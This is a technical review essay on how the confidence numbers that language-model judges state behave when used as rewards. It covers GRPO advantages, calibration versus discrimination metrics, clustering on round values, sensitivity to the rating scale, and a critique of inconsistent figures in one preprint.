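# Coarseness and prompt sensitivity of the confidence numbers that language models state

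## How can a stated confidence serve as a reward?

Stated confidence, which many papers call verbalised confidence, is the number a language model writes when asked how likely an answer is to be correct. Researchers first wanted these numbers so that people could check the doubtful answers. The number can also serve as a reward, a score that determines which answers another model learns to give. This is most attractive for proofs, essays and other work that has no answer key for a program to check against.

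Suppose a model in training, called the policy, is asked how many positive divisors 360 has and answers 24. A second model, the judge, is given the question and the answer and asked for the probability that the answer is correct, as a number from 0 to 100. The judge writes 95. A script divides this by 100, so the answer earns a reward of 0.95. The answer 24 is correct, but no one supplies that information at any point in the process.

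*Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025) includes a baseline in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read a question and another model's answer, wrote a short analysis, and ended with a correctness score between 0.0 and 1.0. In a baseline from *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the judge instead rates a response's overall quality with a whole number from 1 to 10. Unlike a quality rating, a probability can be checked against results. If a judge gives each of a hundred answers an 80% chance of being right, about eighty of them should be right.

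Two other signals can replace the written number. The first is token probability, taken from the model's output distribution. A developer asks the model whether the answer is correct, then divides the probability of "Yes" as the next word by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for one of its six models. The second signal is agreement between samples, which is the share of repeated attempts at the question that give the same answer.

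### Selecting, filtering and training

The simplest way to use a judge's number is to select among answers, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n answers to one question, the judge scores each, and the highest-scoring answer becomes the output. This is usually called best-of-n.

To filter a dataset, a developer sets a threshold, say 80, and keeps only the examples whose scores reach it to train the next model. *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) includes such a filter among its methods for choosing worked solutions for training a smaller model. In that filter, the judge's score covers coherence and clarity as well as correctness.

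Reinforcement learning uses the score more heavily. The policy writes answers, the judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes an early version in which a ready-made model rates each answer from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) takes the reward from a model that reasons at length before scoring, with or without a reference answer.

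*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) is the closest published work to the divisor example. The only reward was a judge's probability that the final answer was correct. A small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, rose from 72.2% to 76.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. It reached 76.9% when trained on the answer key and 72.8% with random rewards. This is encouraging, but the researchers work for the company that built the judge, and they trained one policy per reward. More importantly for this section, their probability comes from a specially trained output layer, corrected with labelled examples, so the result doesn't show whether a number that a judge simply writes down would work as well.

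### What the training algorithm does with the number

Agnihotri and Kapoor trained with a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method in this work. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's reward counts only relative to the rest of the group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / sd

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward of answer *i*, the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards, and *A*ᵢ is the group-relative advantage. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge's score directly as the reward in this formula, and also uses it to pick the better of two answers. That score is the weighted share of checklist items that an answer satisfies, but the formula works the same way for a stated confidence.

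Suppose the policy makes four attempts at the divisor question.

| Answer | Correct? | Judge writes | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | yes | 95 | 0.95 | +0.85 |
| 24, by another route | yes | 90 | 0.90 | +0.43 |
| 20 | no | 90 | 0.90 | +0.43 |
| 12 | no | 65 | 0.65 | −1.71 |

The mean reward is 0.85 and the standard deviation is about 0.117. The judge gave the wrong answer, 20, a confidence of 90. That reward of 0.90 is above the group's mean, so the policy learns to produce the answer more often, as if it were correct. If the judge had written the same number four times, every advantage would be zero. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) contains a short proof that a constant judge score adds no ranking within a group.

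If the judge lowers every number by 30 points, to 65, 60, 60 and 35, the advantages do not change, because the mean also falls by 30 points. Halving the gaps between the numbers doesn't change the advantages either, because the standard deviation halves too. Some versions of GRPO, including the one Agnihotri and Kapoor used, do not divide by the standard deviation, so halving the gaps halves the advantages.

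The level of the numbers therefore cancels out, leaving their order and spacing within the group, as *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) puts it. In a pilot experiment in that paper, the researchers based the reward on a teacher model's probability and tested four forms: the probability itself, its logarithm, its log-odds, and a yes-or-no verdict. The first three put answers in the same order, but the logarithm gave the largest gain on both the mathematics and the coding task. The verdict gave the smallest average gain. Each form was run only once, so the evidence is thin, but it gives some reason to think that spacing matters in training as well as order.

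### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of whether it is too high or too low overall.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten, and averages the gap between each bin's mean confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. The best score is 0. The Brier score is the mean of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the score depends on both calibration and discrimination. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong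 one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one.

Suppose two judges rate the same answers, half of which are right. Judge A gives every answer 50, which is perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues pointed out this case in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) as a weakness of expected calibration error (ECE). Judge B gives each right answer 99 and each wrong one 97, which is wildly overconfident about the wrong answers but ranks every right answer above them.

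*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulates a less obvious case. The simulation has 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each, and an estimator scores each answer using only the true difficulty of the question.

| Judge | ECE | Brier | AUROC, all answers | AUROC, answers to one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 50 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
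| B: 99 if right, 97 if wrong | 0.48 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Difficulty only (Xia and colleagues) | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

A has a better Brier score than B, so a developer who relied on that score would choose the judge that cannot tell answers apart. The simulated estimator does well on all three standard measures, including AUROC, even though it gives every answer to a given question the same number. It appears to separate right answers from wrong ones only because it gives higher numbers to easier questions.

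### Which property each use needs

A threshold compares the scores of answers to different questions with one fixed number, so a score's absolute level has to be meaningful and consistent across questions. At a cut-off of 80, judge B's scores pass every wrong answer and judge A's reject every right one. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025) reports a milder version of this problem with machine-written training prompts. Using one cut-off for all topics changed the mix of topics that remained, because scores were distributed differently in each topic.

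Selection and group-relative training compare only answers to the same question. Judge B would therefore be an ideal selector, even though the overall level of its stated confidence is absurd. It would also train a policy well, though its two-point gaps would produce very small updates without division by the standard deviation. Judge A and the difficulty estimator would be useless for both selection and training.

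Scores that look good over a whole test set can be less useful for choosing among answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each prompt. The judge's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the top-scored answer captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over a random pick. The judge rated the quality of other models' answers, not their probability of being correct.

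Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge, which does give a probability for another model's answer, shows a similar gap. The judge's AUROC was 0.956 over the 25,600 answers the policy wrote during training. In groups of eight with a single right answer, it gave that answer the top score 59.3% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. These groups come from hard questions, so the comparison is not quite fair, but the 59.3% figure is much closer to what the training update uses.

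Liu and colleagues found the same dependence among the steps of a single task. They trained a policy on household chores in a text simulation, with a frozen judge scoring every action after the episode had ended. When asked whether the task would succeed, the judge scored useful actions only 0.05 higher than actions that changed nothing. The gap was 0.36 when it was asked whether each action had helped. The policy completed 69.3% of tasks when trained with the first question, 82.9% with the second, and 72.8% without a judge. The judge was the same model for both questions, so its general ability cannot explain the difference between them.

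A bad level is also easier to fix than a missing order for a developer, who can fit a correction on labelled answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted two parameters on 1,024 labelled answers, stretching and shifting the judge's probabilities without changing their order. No correction of that kind can rank judge A's answers, since judge A gives them all the same number.

### Rating one's own answer and rating another's

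Most evidence about stated confidence comes from models rating themselves. Tian and colleagues asked models for an answer and a probability together, or for the answer first and the probability in a second round. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, probabilities stated with the answer had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.068, compared with 0.140 for probabilities estimated from ten sampled answers. Both methods did poorly on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, with ECEs of 0.389 and 0.451 respectively.

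Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that models were highly overconfident, mostly stating numbers between 80 and 100. One of their requests resembles a judge's task. The model answers a question in one chat, then a fresh chat presents the question with that answer, labelled a "possible answer", and asks how likely it is to be correct. The model is still rating its own answer, but it isn't told so.

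That change of presentation alone affects the stated confidence. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models identical answers to multiple-choice exam questions, placed either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's. The stated confidence was on average 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. The gap ranged from under 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3 30B. A judge whose prompt presents the answer as someone else's should therefore give less inflated confidence than a model rating itself, and error figures from self-rating do not apply directly to the judge.

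Lower stated confidence does not mean better discrimination between right and wrong answers. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, gave five open models answers the models had not produced and asked only for the probability that each was correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, the correct reference answer received just 0.056 more confidence on average than another model's wrong answer to the same question. The two answers got the same number in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer got the higher number in 22%. The models could detect answers of the wrong kind altogether, giving an average of only 0.183 to the reference answer to some other question, but they often missed plausible mistakes, which are the kind a policy is likely to make.

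Kim and Kang also found that models favour answers that match their own. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, although nothing in the prompt identified the writer. A judge that shares the policy's misconceptions would therefore reward them. The test did not exactly match a judge's situation, because the supplied answer was placed where the model's own guess would normally go, and the models were small, at 7 to 9 billion parameters. Kim and Kang's advice to calibrate a judge on answers from the source it will rate still applies to any judge used as a reward. In training, that source is the policy.

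## Which numbers do models state?

The judge in the divisor example wrote 95, 90, 90 and 65, and real models state similar numbers. In a 2023 study, Xiong and colleagues asked models to answer questions and state their confidence in each answer. The confidences were usually multiples of 5, mostly between 80 and 100. The study covered five models, from the small open model Vicuna to GPT-4, and eight datasets ranging from school arithmetic to professional law. Xiong and colleagues suggested that the models might be imitating people, who also talk about confidence in round, high numbers.

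GPT-4 showed judge A's problem, giving every answer the same number, in a real test on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. When GPT-4 answered directly, its ECE was 0.31 and its AUROC 0.81. When it reasoned step by step before answering, its accuracy rose to 93.6%, and it stated a confidence of 100 for every answer. ECE fell to 0.064, the gap between 100% and 93.6%. Calibration improved greatly, but AUROC fell to 0.5 because every answer was tied.

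### Eight values for a whole test set

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, counted the confidence values that models use. They asked Qwen3-32B, an open model, to label 872 film reviews from the standard sentiment test SST-2 as positive or negative and to state a confidence from 0 to 100. Qwen3-32B used only eight numbers: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98. More than half of its confidences were 95.

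Harder tasks with more labels barely changed the number of different confidence values that models stated. Qwen3-32B used 11 values when it sorted reviews into five grades of sentiment and 12 when it sorted questions into ten topics. It also used 11 when it judged how well products matched search queries, although that test had 8,604 examples.

Merdjanovska and colleagues also measured the share of confidence scores that fell on the five most common values. It was 92% for a single stated confidence, averaged over the four datasets. It was 93% when the model gave its two best guesses with a confidence for each and the researchers kept the top guess's confidence. It dropped to 45% when they averaged the confidences from four attempts at the same example. Averaging creates new values, such as 92.5 from two 95s and two 90s, so the lower share doesn't mean that the model used a finer scale.

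Results for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were similar, at 96%, 95% and 42% for the three methods. Letting the models reason before they answered made little difference, as the five most common values still covered 89% of single stated confidences for Qwen3-32B and 90% for Claude. In all of these results, the models were rating their own labels.

### What the missing thresholds cost

A company that labels reviews automatically might reject every label below a chosen confidence threshold and send those reviews to a person. On SST-2, one threshold rejects 205 of Qwen3-32B's labels, or 23.6%, and leaves labels that are 97.9% accurate. The next threshold rejects 345 labels, or 39.7%, and leaves labels that are 98.7% accurate. A company that needs 98% accuracy must use the stricter threshold, because the 140 labels in between all have the same confidence.

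The percentages imply that about 7 of those 140 labels were wrong, so the company has to give up about 133 correct labels to remove 7 mistakes.

The 98% target makes the jump look as bad as possible, since the looser threshold misses it by only a tenth of a point. A crude workaround would be to reject about 24 of the 140 tied labels at random, which would bring expected accuracy to 98% with only about 26% of labels rejected. This works only on average, and the company still wouldn't know which of the tied labels were wrong. Merdjanovska and colleagues instead use the probabilities of the digits to fill the gap between thresholds.

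A developer who filters training data by stated confidence would face the same jumps. With Qwen3-32B's eight values, a cut-off of 91 keeps the same examples as a cut-off of 95, so the developer can trade the size of the dataset against its accuracy only in large steps.

### Why coarse scores can look better than they are

Coarseness also distorts comparisons between methods of measuring confidence. Researchers often compare these methods using an accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected. The area under the curve scores the method, and higher is better. By convention, accuracy counts as 100% once no answers remain.

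A method with thousands of distinct values gives a point almost everywhere on this curve, but one with eight values gives only a few, and the researcher has to decide how to join them. Drawing straight lines means assuming that accuracy climbs steadily from one point to the next, while drawing steps keeps accuracy at its last measured level until the next threshold.

For a model that is right 80% of the time and always states 95, the curve has two points: 80% accuracy with nothing rejected and, by convention, 100% with everything rejected. Joining them with a straight line gives an area of 0.90, while joining them with steps gives 0.80, which is the model's accuracy. The stated confidence contains no information about which answers are right, so the extra 0.10 comes entirely from how the points are joined.

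Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five methods in both ways, using Qwen3-32B and averaging over the four datasets. The five were the three methods based on stated confidence, the token probability of the chosen label, and agreement between four attempts (consistency sampling).

| Method | Share on the five most common values | Area with straight lines | Area with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency sampling | 100% | 0.808 (1st) | 0.683 (5th) |
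| Stated confidence | 92% | 0.758 (2nd) | 0.713 (4th) |
| Stated confidence, two guesses | 93% | 0.757 (3rd) | 0.731 (2nd) |
| Stated confidence, mean of four | 45% | 0.741 (4th) | 0.734 (1st) |
| Token probability of the label | 0% | 0.723 (5th) | 0.723 (3rd) |

Consistency sampling fell from first place to last. With four attempts, the agreement rate can only be a multiple of one quarter, so the method has at most four values and gains the most from straight lines. Token probability takes so many values that its area did not change. Consistency sampling also has the lowest AUROC of the five methods, at 0.573, which supports at least the bottom of the ranking by steps. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which token probabilities were unavailable, consistency sampling fell from first to last of the remaining four methods.

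More attempts would give more values, so the result doesn't count against agreement between attempts in general. Drawing the curve in steps also slightly understates the method in the middle, where a developer can reject some tied answers at random and land between two points. Steps are accurate for the answers tied at the highest value, because rejecting some of those at random doesn't change expected accuracy, whereas a straight line would show it rising steadily to 100%.

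Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend using steps for all such comparisons. They found that the public code of several earlier papers uses straight lines, so some published rankings may favour the coarsest methods. A developer who chose a reward signal from such a ranking could easily pick one that produces many ties.

### Coarseness, narrow range and saturation

Descriptions of stated confidence often confuse three faults. Coarseness means the model uses few distinct values. A narrow range means its numbers lie close together, anywhere on the scale. Saturation means they cluster near the top of the scale, so right and wrong answers get the same number. These invented sets of eight confidences show each fault largely on its own.

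| Main fault | Stated confidences | Distinct values | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarseness | 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, 90, 90, 90 | 3 | 10 to 90 |
| Narrow range | 61, 62, 64, 65, 66, 67, 68, 70 | 8 | 61 to 70 |
| Saturation | 5, 40, 72, 88, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 5 | 5 to 100 |

A narrow range does little harm in group-relative training that divides by the standard deviation, although small random changes in the numbers can more easily reverse the order of the answers. But a filter set at 80 would reject all eight answers in the narrow set, however good they were.

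Coarseness produces ties anywhere on the scale, while saturation produces them among the highest-scoring answers, which best-of-n has to choose between. In the saturated set, the judge's scores separate out the weak answers but don't distinguish the best four. If all eight answers belonged to one question, training would still push the policy away from the weak ones. As the policy improved, more of its answers would reach 100, and more groups would have no score differences to learn from.

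A cluster of high numbers can be justified, though. If all four answers at 100 are correct, they should have the same confidence. A researcher therefore cannot establish saturation from a histogram of stated confidence without also knowing which answers were right.

The faults can occur separately in practice. *PRAIB* (2026) had models review conference papers and rate their confidence in each review from 1 to 5. Most models gave almost only 4s and 5s. DeepSeek gave a 4 in about 99% of its reviews, so its scores were about as coarse and narrow as possible, but nearly all of them were one step below the top of the scale.

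Errors in data processing can also produce a misleading spread. In the first version of *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), a comparison of 33 models on exam questions, the program that read GPT-oss-120B's replies filled in a value of 50 in 980 cases. As a result, the paper reported that this model had the most variable confidence of all, with an AUROC of 0.53. On the 518 genuine confidences, the AUROC was 0.80.

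### Current models rating their own answers

Newer models still state a few values most of the time. Dai and Wang (2026) found in *Beyond 0–100* that three values made up between 78% and 92% of the confidences from each of six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Models differ much more in where their numbers cluster. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI agents that answer questions, GPT-5.6 Sol placed almost all its confidences between 90 and 100, while Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale.

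The same GPT model was far less confident on a different task. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers and asked them to match each to its writer's age and gender. In the plainest version of the task, GPT-5.6 Sol had a mean confidence of 64% and was right 63% of the time. Claude Fable 5 had a mean confidence of 67% but was right 94% of the time. DeepSeek V4 had a mean confidence of 88% and was right 23% of the time, which is below the one in three expected from guessing. Three texts are too few to establish how accurate these models usually are, but the results show that two models can state similar confidence with very different accuracy.

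Current models can also state numbers at the bottom of the scale. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), models tried to name the author of a story, paper, review or online comment and stated their confidence.

| Model | Right answers | Mean stated confidence | Wrong answers at 80 or more, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.9% | 14.9% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14.8% | 22.3% | 3.3% |
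| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.9% | 13.9% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5% | 43% | 5.1% |

Three of the four models in the table had mean confidences below 25%, very different from the range that Xiong and colleagues found in 2023. The low numbers were also informative. Claude Opus 5.5 stated 25% or more for 18.1% of texts, and it was right on 76.2% of those. However, naming a stranger from a single text is obviously difficult. The error in a plausible but mistaken proof is much less obvious, so these results don't show that the judge would state a low number for such a proof.

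*EarthRecord* (2026) tested twelve models on questions about changes in land, using satellite records with and without altered data from one instrument. In 226 runs, the alteration led a model to a wrong answer and the model stated its confidence for both versions. Mean confidence in these runs fell only from 0.86 to 0.79, and confidence did not fall at all in 100 of them. Most of the models' written reports on these wrong answers either didn't mention the sensors or gave only a general caution about them, which may explain why confidence fell so little.

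### Judges rating other models' answers

Most evidence about models used as judges comes from scores for quality or correctness rather than from stated probabilities. These scores vary widely between judges, even for the same answers. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several models scored the same candidate solutions to research-level mathematics problems on a scale from 1 to 10. The two GPT-OSS judges, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, used a broad part of the scale. Two Qwen3 judges gave scores concentrated near 10, and the concentration was stronger for the larger one, which has 235 billion parameters.

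*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports similar clustering when GPT-5-mini marked answers on a scale from 0 to 5. The model gave the maximum in 78.9% of 2,284 evaluations, which covered mathematics, science, code, instruction-following and open-ended requests. GPT-5-mini had also written the answers, so the test combines judging with self-rating. The 78.9% is not an error rate, because some of those top marks were surely deserved.

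Other current judges are stricter. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from scientists' requests to AI agents, three judges scored 1,602 runs by nine models. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a mean overall score of 5.37, compared with 6.24 from Grok 4.5 and 6.38 from Qwen3.8-Max. The judges ranked the runs similarly, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.83, but a fixed threshold would pass different runs depending on the judge.

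GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest of the three judges in *K-Bench*, although it had stated confidence between 90 and 100 for almost all its own answers in the question-answering audit. The tasks and requests differed, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that models state less confidence in an answer when it appears to be someone else's.

Landesberg measured how often judges give tied scores to answers to the same prompt, which the overall figures above don't show. The study, which again used quality scores, compared five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts and found a tie rate of 24.8% for GPT-5.2. Picking the answer GPT-5.2 scored highest still captured 69.4% of the improvement available from perfect selection.

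## Do the scale and the format of the request set the number?

Suppose a model writes 95 for half of its answers. It may be copying people, as Xiong and colleagues suggested, since people say they are "95% sure" much more often than "93% sure". It may favour numbers such as 90, 95 and 100 in any context because they are common in its training text. Or it may really estimate its chance of being right, but only at a few levels, and write one familiar number for each.

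The difference matters to a developer who wants to use a judge's numbers as a reward. If the judge's estimate is itself rough, changing the scale won't make it finer. If the judge has a finer estimate but habitually writes certain numbers, a scale without those numbers might show more of the detail.

Changing the scale is one way to tell these explanations apart. For example, a model might write 95 on a scale from 0 to 100.

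| Scale offered | If the model converts a real estimate | If the model favours common numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 19 | 20 or 15 |
| 60 to 100, where 60 means no confidence | 98 | 95 |
| 3 to 38 | 36 | 35, or a number off the scale |

The idea that models imitate people is harder to test with an unusual scale such as 3 to 38, since hardly anyone rates confidence that way. Imitation is also hard to separate from a preference for common numbers, which are common because people write them. The prediction is clearer when the request changes from numbers to words. If the model imitates people, it should follow their habits in each format, even if those habits imply different levels of confidence.

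All of these explanations could be partly true. For example, a rough estimate might determine the region of the scale, and habit the exact number within it.

### Numbers and phrases from the same model

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity*, compared confidence stated in numbers with confidence stated in words, using Meta's Llama-2 chat models, which are now several generations old. The models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer, either by writing a number between 0 and 1 or by choosing a phrase such as "Highly Likely" from a fixed list. The researchers converted the phrases to numbers using earlier work on how people understand such phrases.

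On CommonsenseQA, a set of 1,221 everyday reasoning questions, the largest model (70 billion parameters) wrote 0.8 for 955 answers. When it had to choose a phrase instead of writing a number, it chose one that stood for 0.9 for 1,172 answers. Accuracy was about 70% with both formats. The table gives this model's results on all four datasets, including ARC-Challenge (school science) and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects).

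| Dataset | Accuracy, numbers | Share at 0.7 | Share at 0.8 | Accuracy, phrases | Share at the phrase worth 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 70.7% | 18% | 78% | 70.1% | 96% |
| ARC-Challenge | 70.8% | 25% | 71% | 67.8% | 96% |
| MMLU | 53.2% | 30% | 67% | 51.8% | 97% |
| TruthfulQA | 43.5% | 40% | 50% | 36.6% | 88% |

The usual confidence rose by ten points when the format changed from numbers to phrases, but the researchers had assigned the phrase its value of 0.9, and the model never wrote that number. A rise without any gain in accuracy would also be expected if the model were imitating. The conversion accounts for most of the difference in ECE on CommonsenseQA, which was 0.069 with numbers and 0.189 with phrases. If the researchers had set the phrase at 0.7, most of the error would have disappeared without any change in the model.

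The number format also shows some slight real self-assessment. The model's accuracy was 27 points lower on TruthfulQA than on CommonsenseQA, and many of its ratings moved from 0.8 to 0.7. This lowered its mean confidence only from about 0.77 to 0.75. Most of this shift didn't show up in the phrases, because the model still gave nearly all answers the same one.

Model size made little difference to the most common confidence number. The 7-billion-parameter model also wrote 0.8 most often on CommonsenseQA, although only 53% of its answers were right.

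The request allowed any decimal between 0 and 1, but all 1,221 of the largest model's confidence numbers on CommonsenseQA were multiples of 0.1. In practice, the model used the scale as if it were whole numbers from 0 to 10.

### Changing the steps and the ends of the scale

The broadest test of scales is a preprint first released as *Rescaling Confidence* (Dai, 2026) and later, in a longer version, as Dai and Wang's *Beyond 0–100*. Six models answered questions from MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA and rated their confidence in their answers. Every request described the bottom of the scale as no confidence and the top as absolute certainty, so only the numbers changed.

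Dai and Wang compared one set of scales that started at 0 and ended at 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. They measured "metacognitive efficiency", which is supposed to be 1 when confidence reflects everything the model knew in answering and 0 when it reflects none of it. The average was 0.70 on the 0–5 scale, 0.82 on 0–20 and 0.76 on 0–100, and every model did best on 0–20. The preprint's main practical recommendation is to use 0–20 as an alternative to the usual percentage scale.

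Another set of scales kept the top at 100 and raised the bottom to 20, 40 or 60. Raising it to 20 made little difference, but raising it to 60 lowered every model's efficiency, from 0.92 to 0.69 for GPT-5.2. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's confidences covered 12.4% of the 0–100 scale but a reported 7.2% of the 60–100 scale, or less than three points. This drop is puzzling because a model that converted a real estimate to the new scale would still cover about 12% of it, and a model that kept writing the same numbers would cover 31% (12.4 of 40 points).

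Unusual scales gave the best evidence of a preference for common numbers. On a scale from 0 to 73, 71% to 83% of confidences were multiples of five, depending on the model. On a scale from 3 to 38, where only 7 of the 36 whole numbers are multiples of five, the share was 58% to 68%. In 9% to 21% of replies on this second scale, the number fell outside the range by more than a twentieth of its width. The numbers that weren't multiples of five suggest that models adapted to the scale to some extent.

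Dai and Wang also looked at token probabilities for two open models on MMLU. On the 0–100 scale, multiples of five had 92.4% of the probability for Llama 4 Maverick and 94.1% for Qwen3-235B. On the 0–20 scale, the shares were 67.3% and 69.8%. The researchers took this as a sign that the clustering comes from common numbers rather than self-assessment.

That reading goes too far. The models always wrote their most probable token, so the probabilities mostly show the same preference as the replies. The drop in multiples of five on the 0–20 scale is also consistent with models converting their answers from a 0–100 scale. A model that turns 95 into 19 and 90 into 18 will write fewer multiples of five, even if its estimate is just as rough.

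### Problems with the 0–20 result

Several of the preprint's figures contradict one another. The easiest to check is entropy, which measures how widely the confidences are spread. It is 0 bits if a model always writes the same number and 1 bit if it splits its answers equally between two. On GSM8K, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 for 69.2% of answers, so entropy must be at least 0.89 bits, the value it would have if all the other answers shared one number. The preprint reports 0.88, although the model used 14 values. Since the top three values covered 93.4% of answers, the true figure must be at least 1.3 bits.

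The figure reported for GPT-5.2's confidences on MMLU is also too low, at 1.48 bits when the minimum is about 1.9. Mistakenly using natural logarithms would explain this figure, but Gemini's would still be too low.

The AUROC for Gemini is also impossible, and this matters more for a reward. On MMLU, Gemini gave 66.1% of its answers a confidence of 100, and 83% of those were right. Its accuracy over all the answers was 82%. It follows that 67% of its right answers and 62% of its wrong ones had the maximum. If *a* and *b* are these two shares, the best possible AUROC is

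1 − *b*(1 − *a*/2)

because a right answer can at most tie with a wrong one that already has 100. This comes to just under 0.6. The same calculation gives at most 0.63 on GSM8K and 0.64 on TruthfulQA, yet the reported average over the three datasets is 0.79.

Other figures are too regular. When GPT-5.2 wrote 95, the number it gave most often, it was right 89% of the time on MMLU, 85% on GSM8K and 81% on TruthfulQA. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 6, 10 and 14 points. For each of the other five models, the gap also rises by exactly four points from one dataset to the next. Most of these accuracies come from a few hundred answers, so sampling error alone would move them by a point or two, and twelve identical differences are very unlikely to have arisen by chance.

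The GSM8K accuracy scores look wrong. The preprint reports 78% for GPT-5.2 and 75% for Gemini 3.1 Pro when the models were asked to solve each problem step by step. Three years earlier, GPT-4 scored 93.6% with step-by-step reasoning in Xiong and colleagues' study. An error in reading the models' answers could produce such low scores, and it would also corrupt every measure that depends on which answers were right.

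Even with sound data, the measure of efficiency would be a poor way to compare scales. It comes from meta-d′, a measure psychologists use for how well confidence tracks correctness. The standard version fits a statistical model to the whole distribution of confidence ratings. Dai and Wang instead divide the ratings into high and low at a single cut-off, and compute

*z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *H* is the share of right answers with high confidence, *F* is the share of wrong answers with high confidence, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations of a normal curve.

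The cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.95 are applied after every scale has been converted to run from 0 to 1, so the same written number can fall on different sides of a cut-off. At the 0.9 cut-off, a 95 on the 0–100 scale becomes 0.95 and counts as high, while a 95 on the 60–100 scale becomes 0.875 and counts as low. A model that wrote the same numbers on both scales could therefore seem to have lost some of its self-knowledge, even though its AUROC would not change.

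The same effect may explain part of the 0–20 scale's advantage over the 0–10 scale. Only values above 0.9 count as high, so both 19 and 20 qualify on the 0–20 scale, but only 10 qualifies on the 0–10 scale, because 9 is exactly 0.9.

This preprint therefore gives no reliable support for the 0–20 recommendation or for the exact figures on raised bounds and odd ranges, although it is plausible that models keep writing multiples of five on unusual scales. Merdjanovska and colleagues, among others, found the general clustering on round numbers independently of the preprint.

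### Other comparisons of scales

Only one outside study seems to have tested the 0–20 claim directly. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of when models should decline to answer, compared 0–20 with 0–100 for one of OpenAI's small models. The model rated its answers to PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about obscure subjects. The Brier score and ECE were nearly the same on both scales. The result gives no reason to switch scales, though one small model on one dataset can't rule out a benefit elsewhere, and neither measure isolates discrimination.

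Evidence from judges is closer to the use that matters here. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) compares 0–1 and 0–100 scales for models that judged something and then rated their confidence in the verdict. Confidence numbers requested on the 0–100 scale were among the best calibrated, particularly when the prompt also let the model express uncertainty in its reasoning. This is still partly self-rating, because the number describes the judge's own verdict. A developer would have to take the verdict into account before using the number as a reward, because a judge that is 90% sure an answer is wrong should give that answer a reward of 0.10.

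Judging by the Llama-2 numbers, the choice between 0–1 and 0–100 might matter, even though the scales differ only by a decimal point. If a model treats 0–1 as a request for one decimal place, it has to choose between 0.9 and 1.0, whereas on 0–100 it could write 95. The larger scale gives it one more familiar value near the top, where most of its answers are. This small gain in resolution improves discrimination only if the model uses 95 for answers that are correct more often than those at 90.

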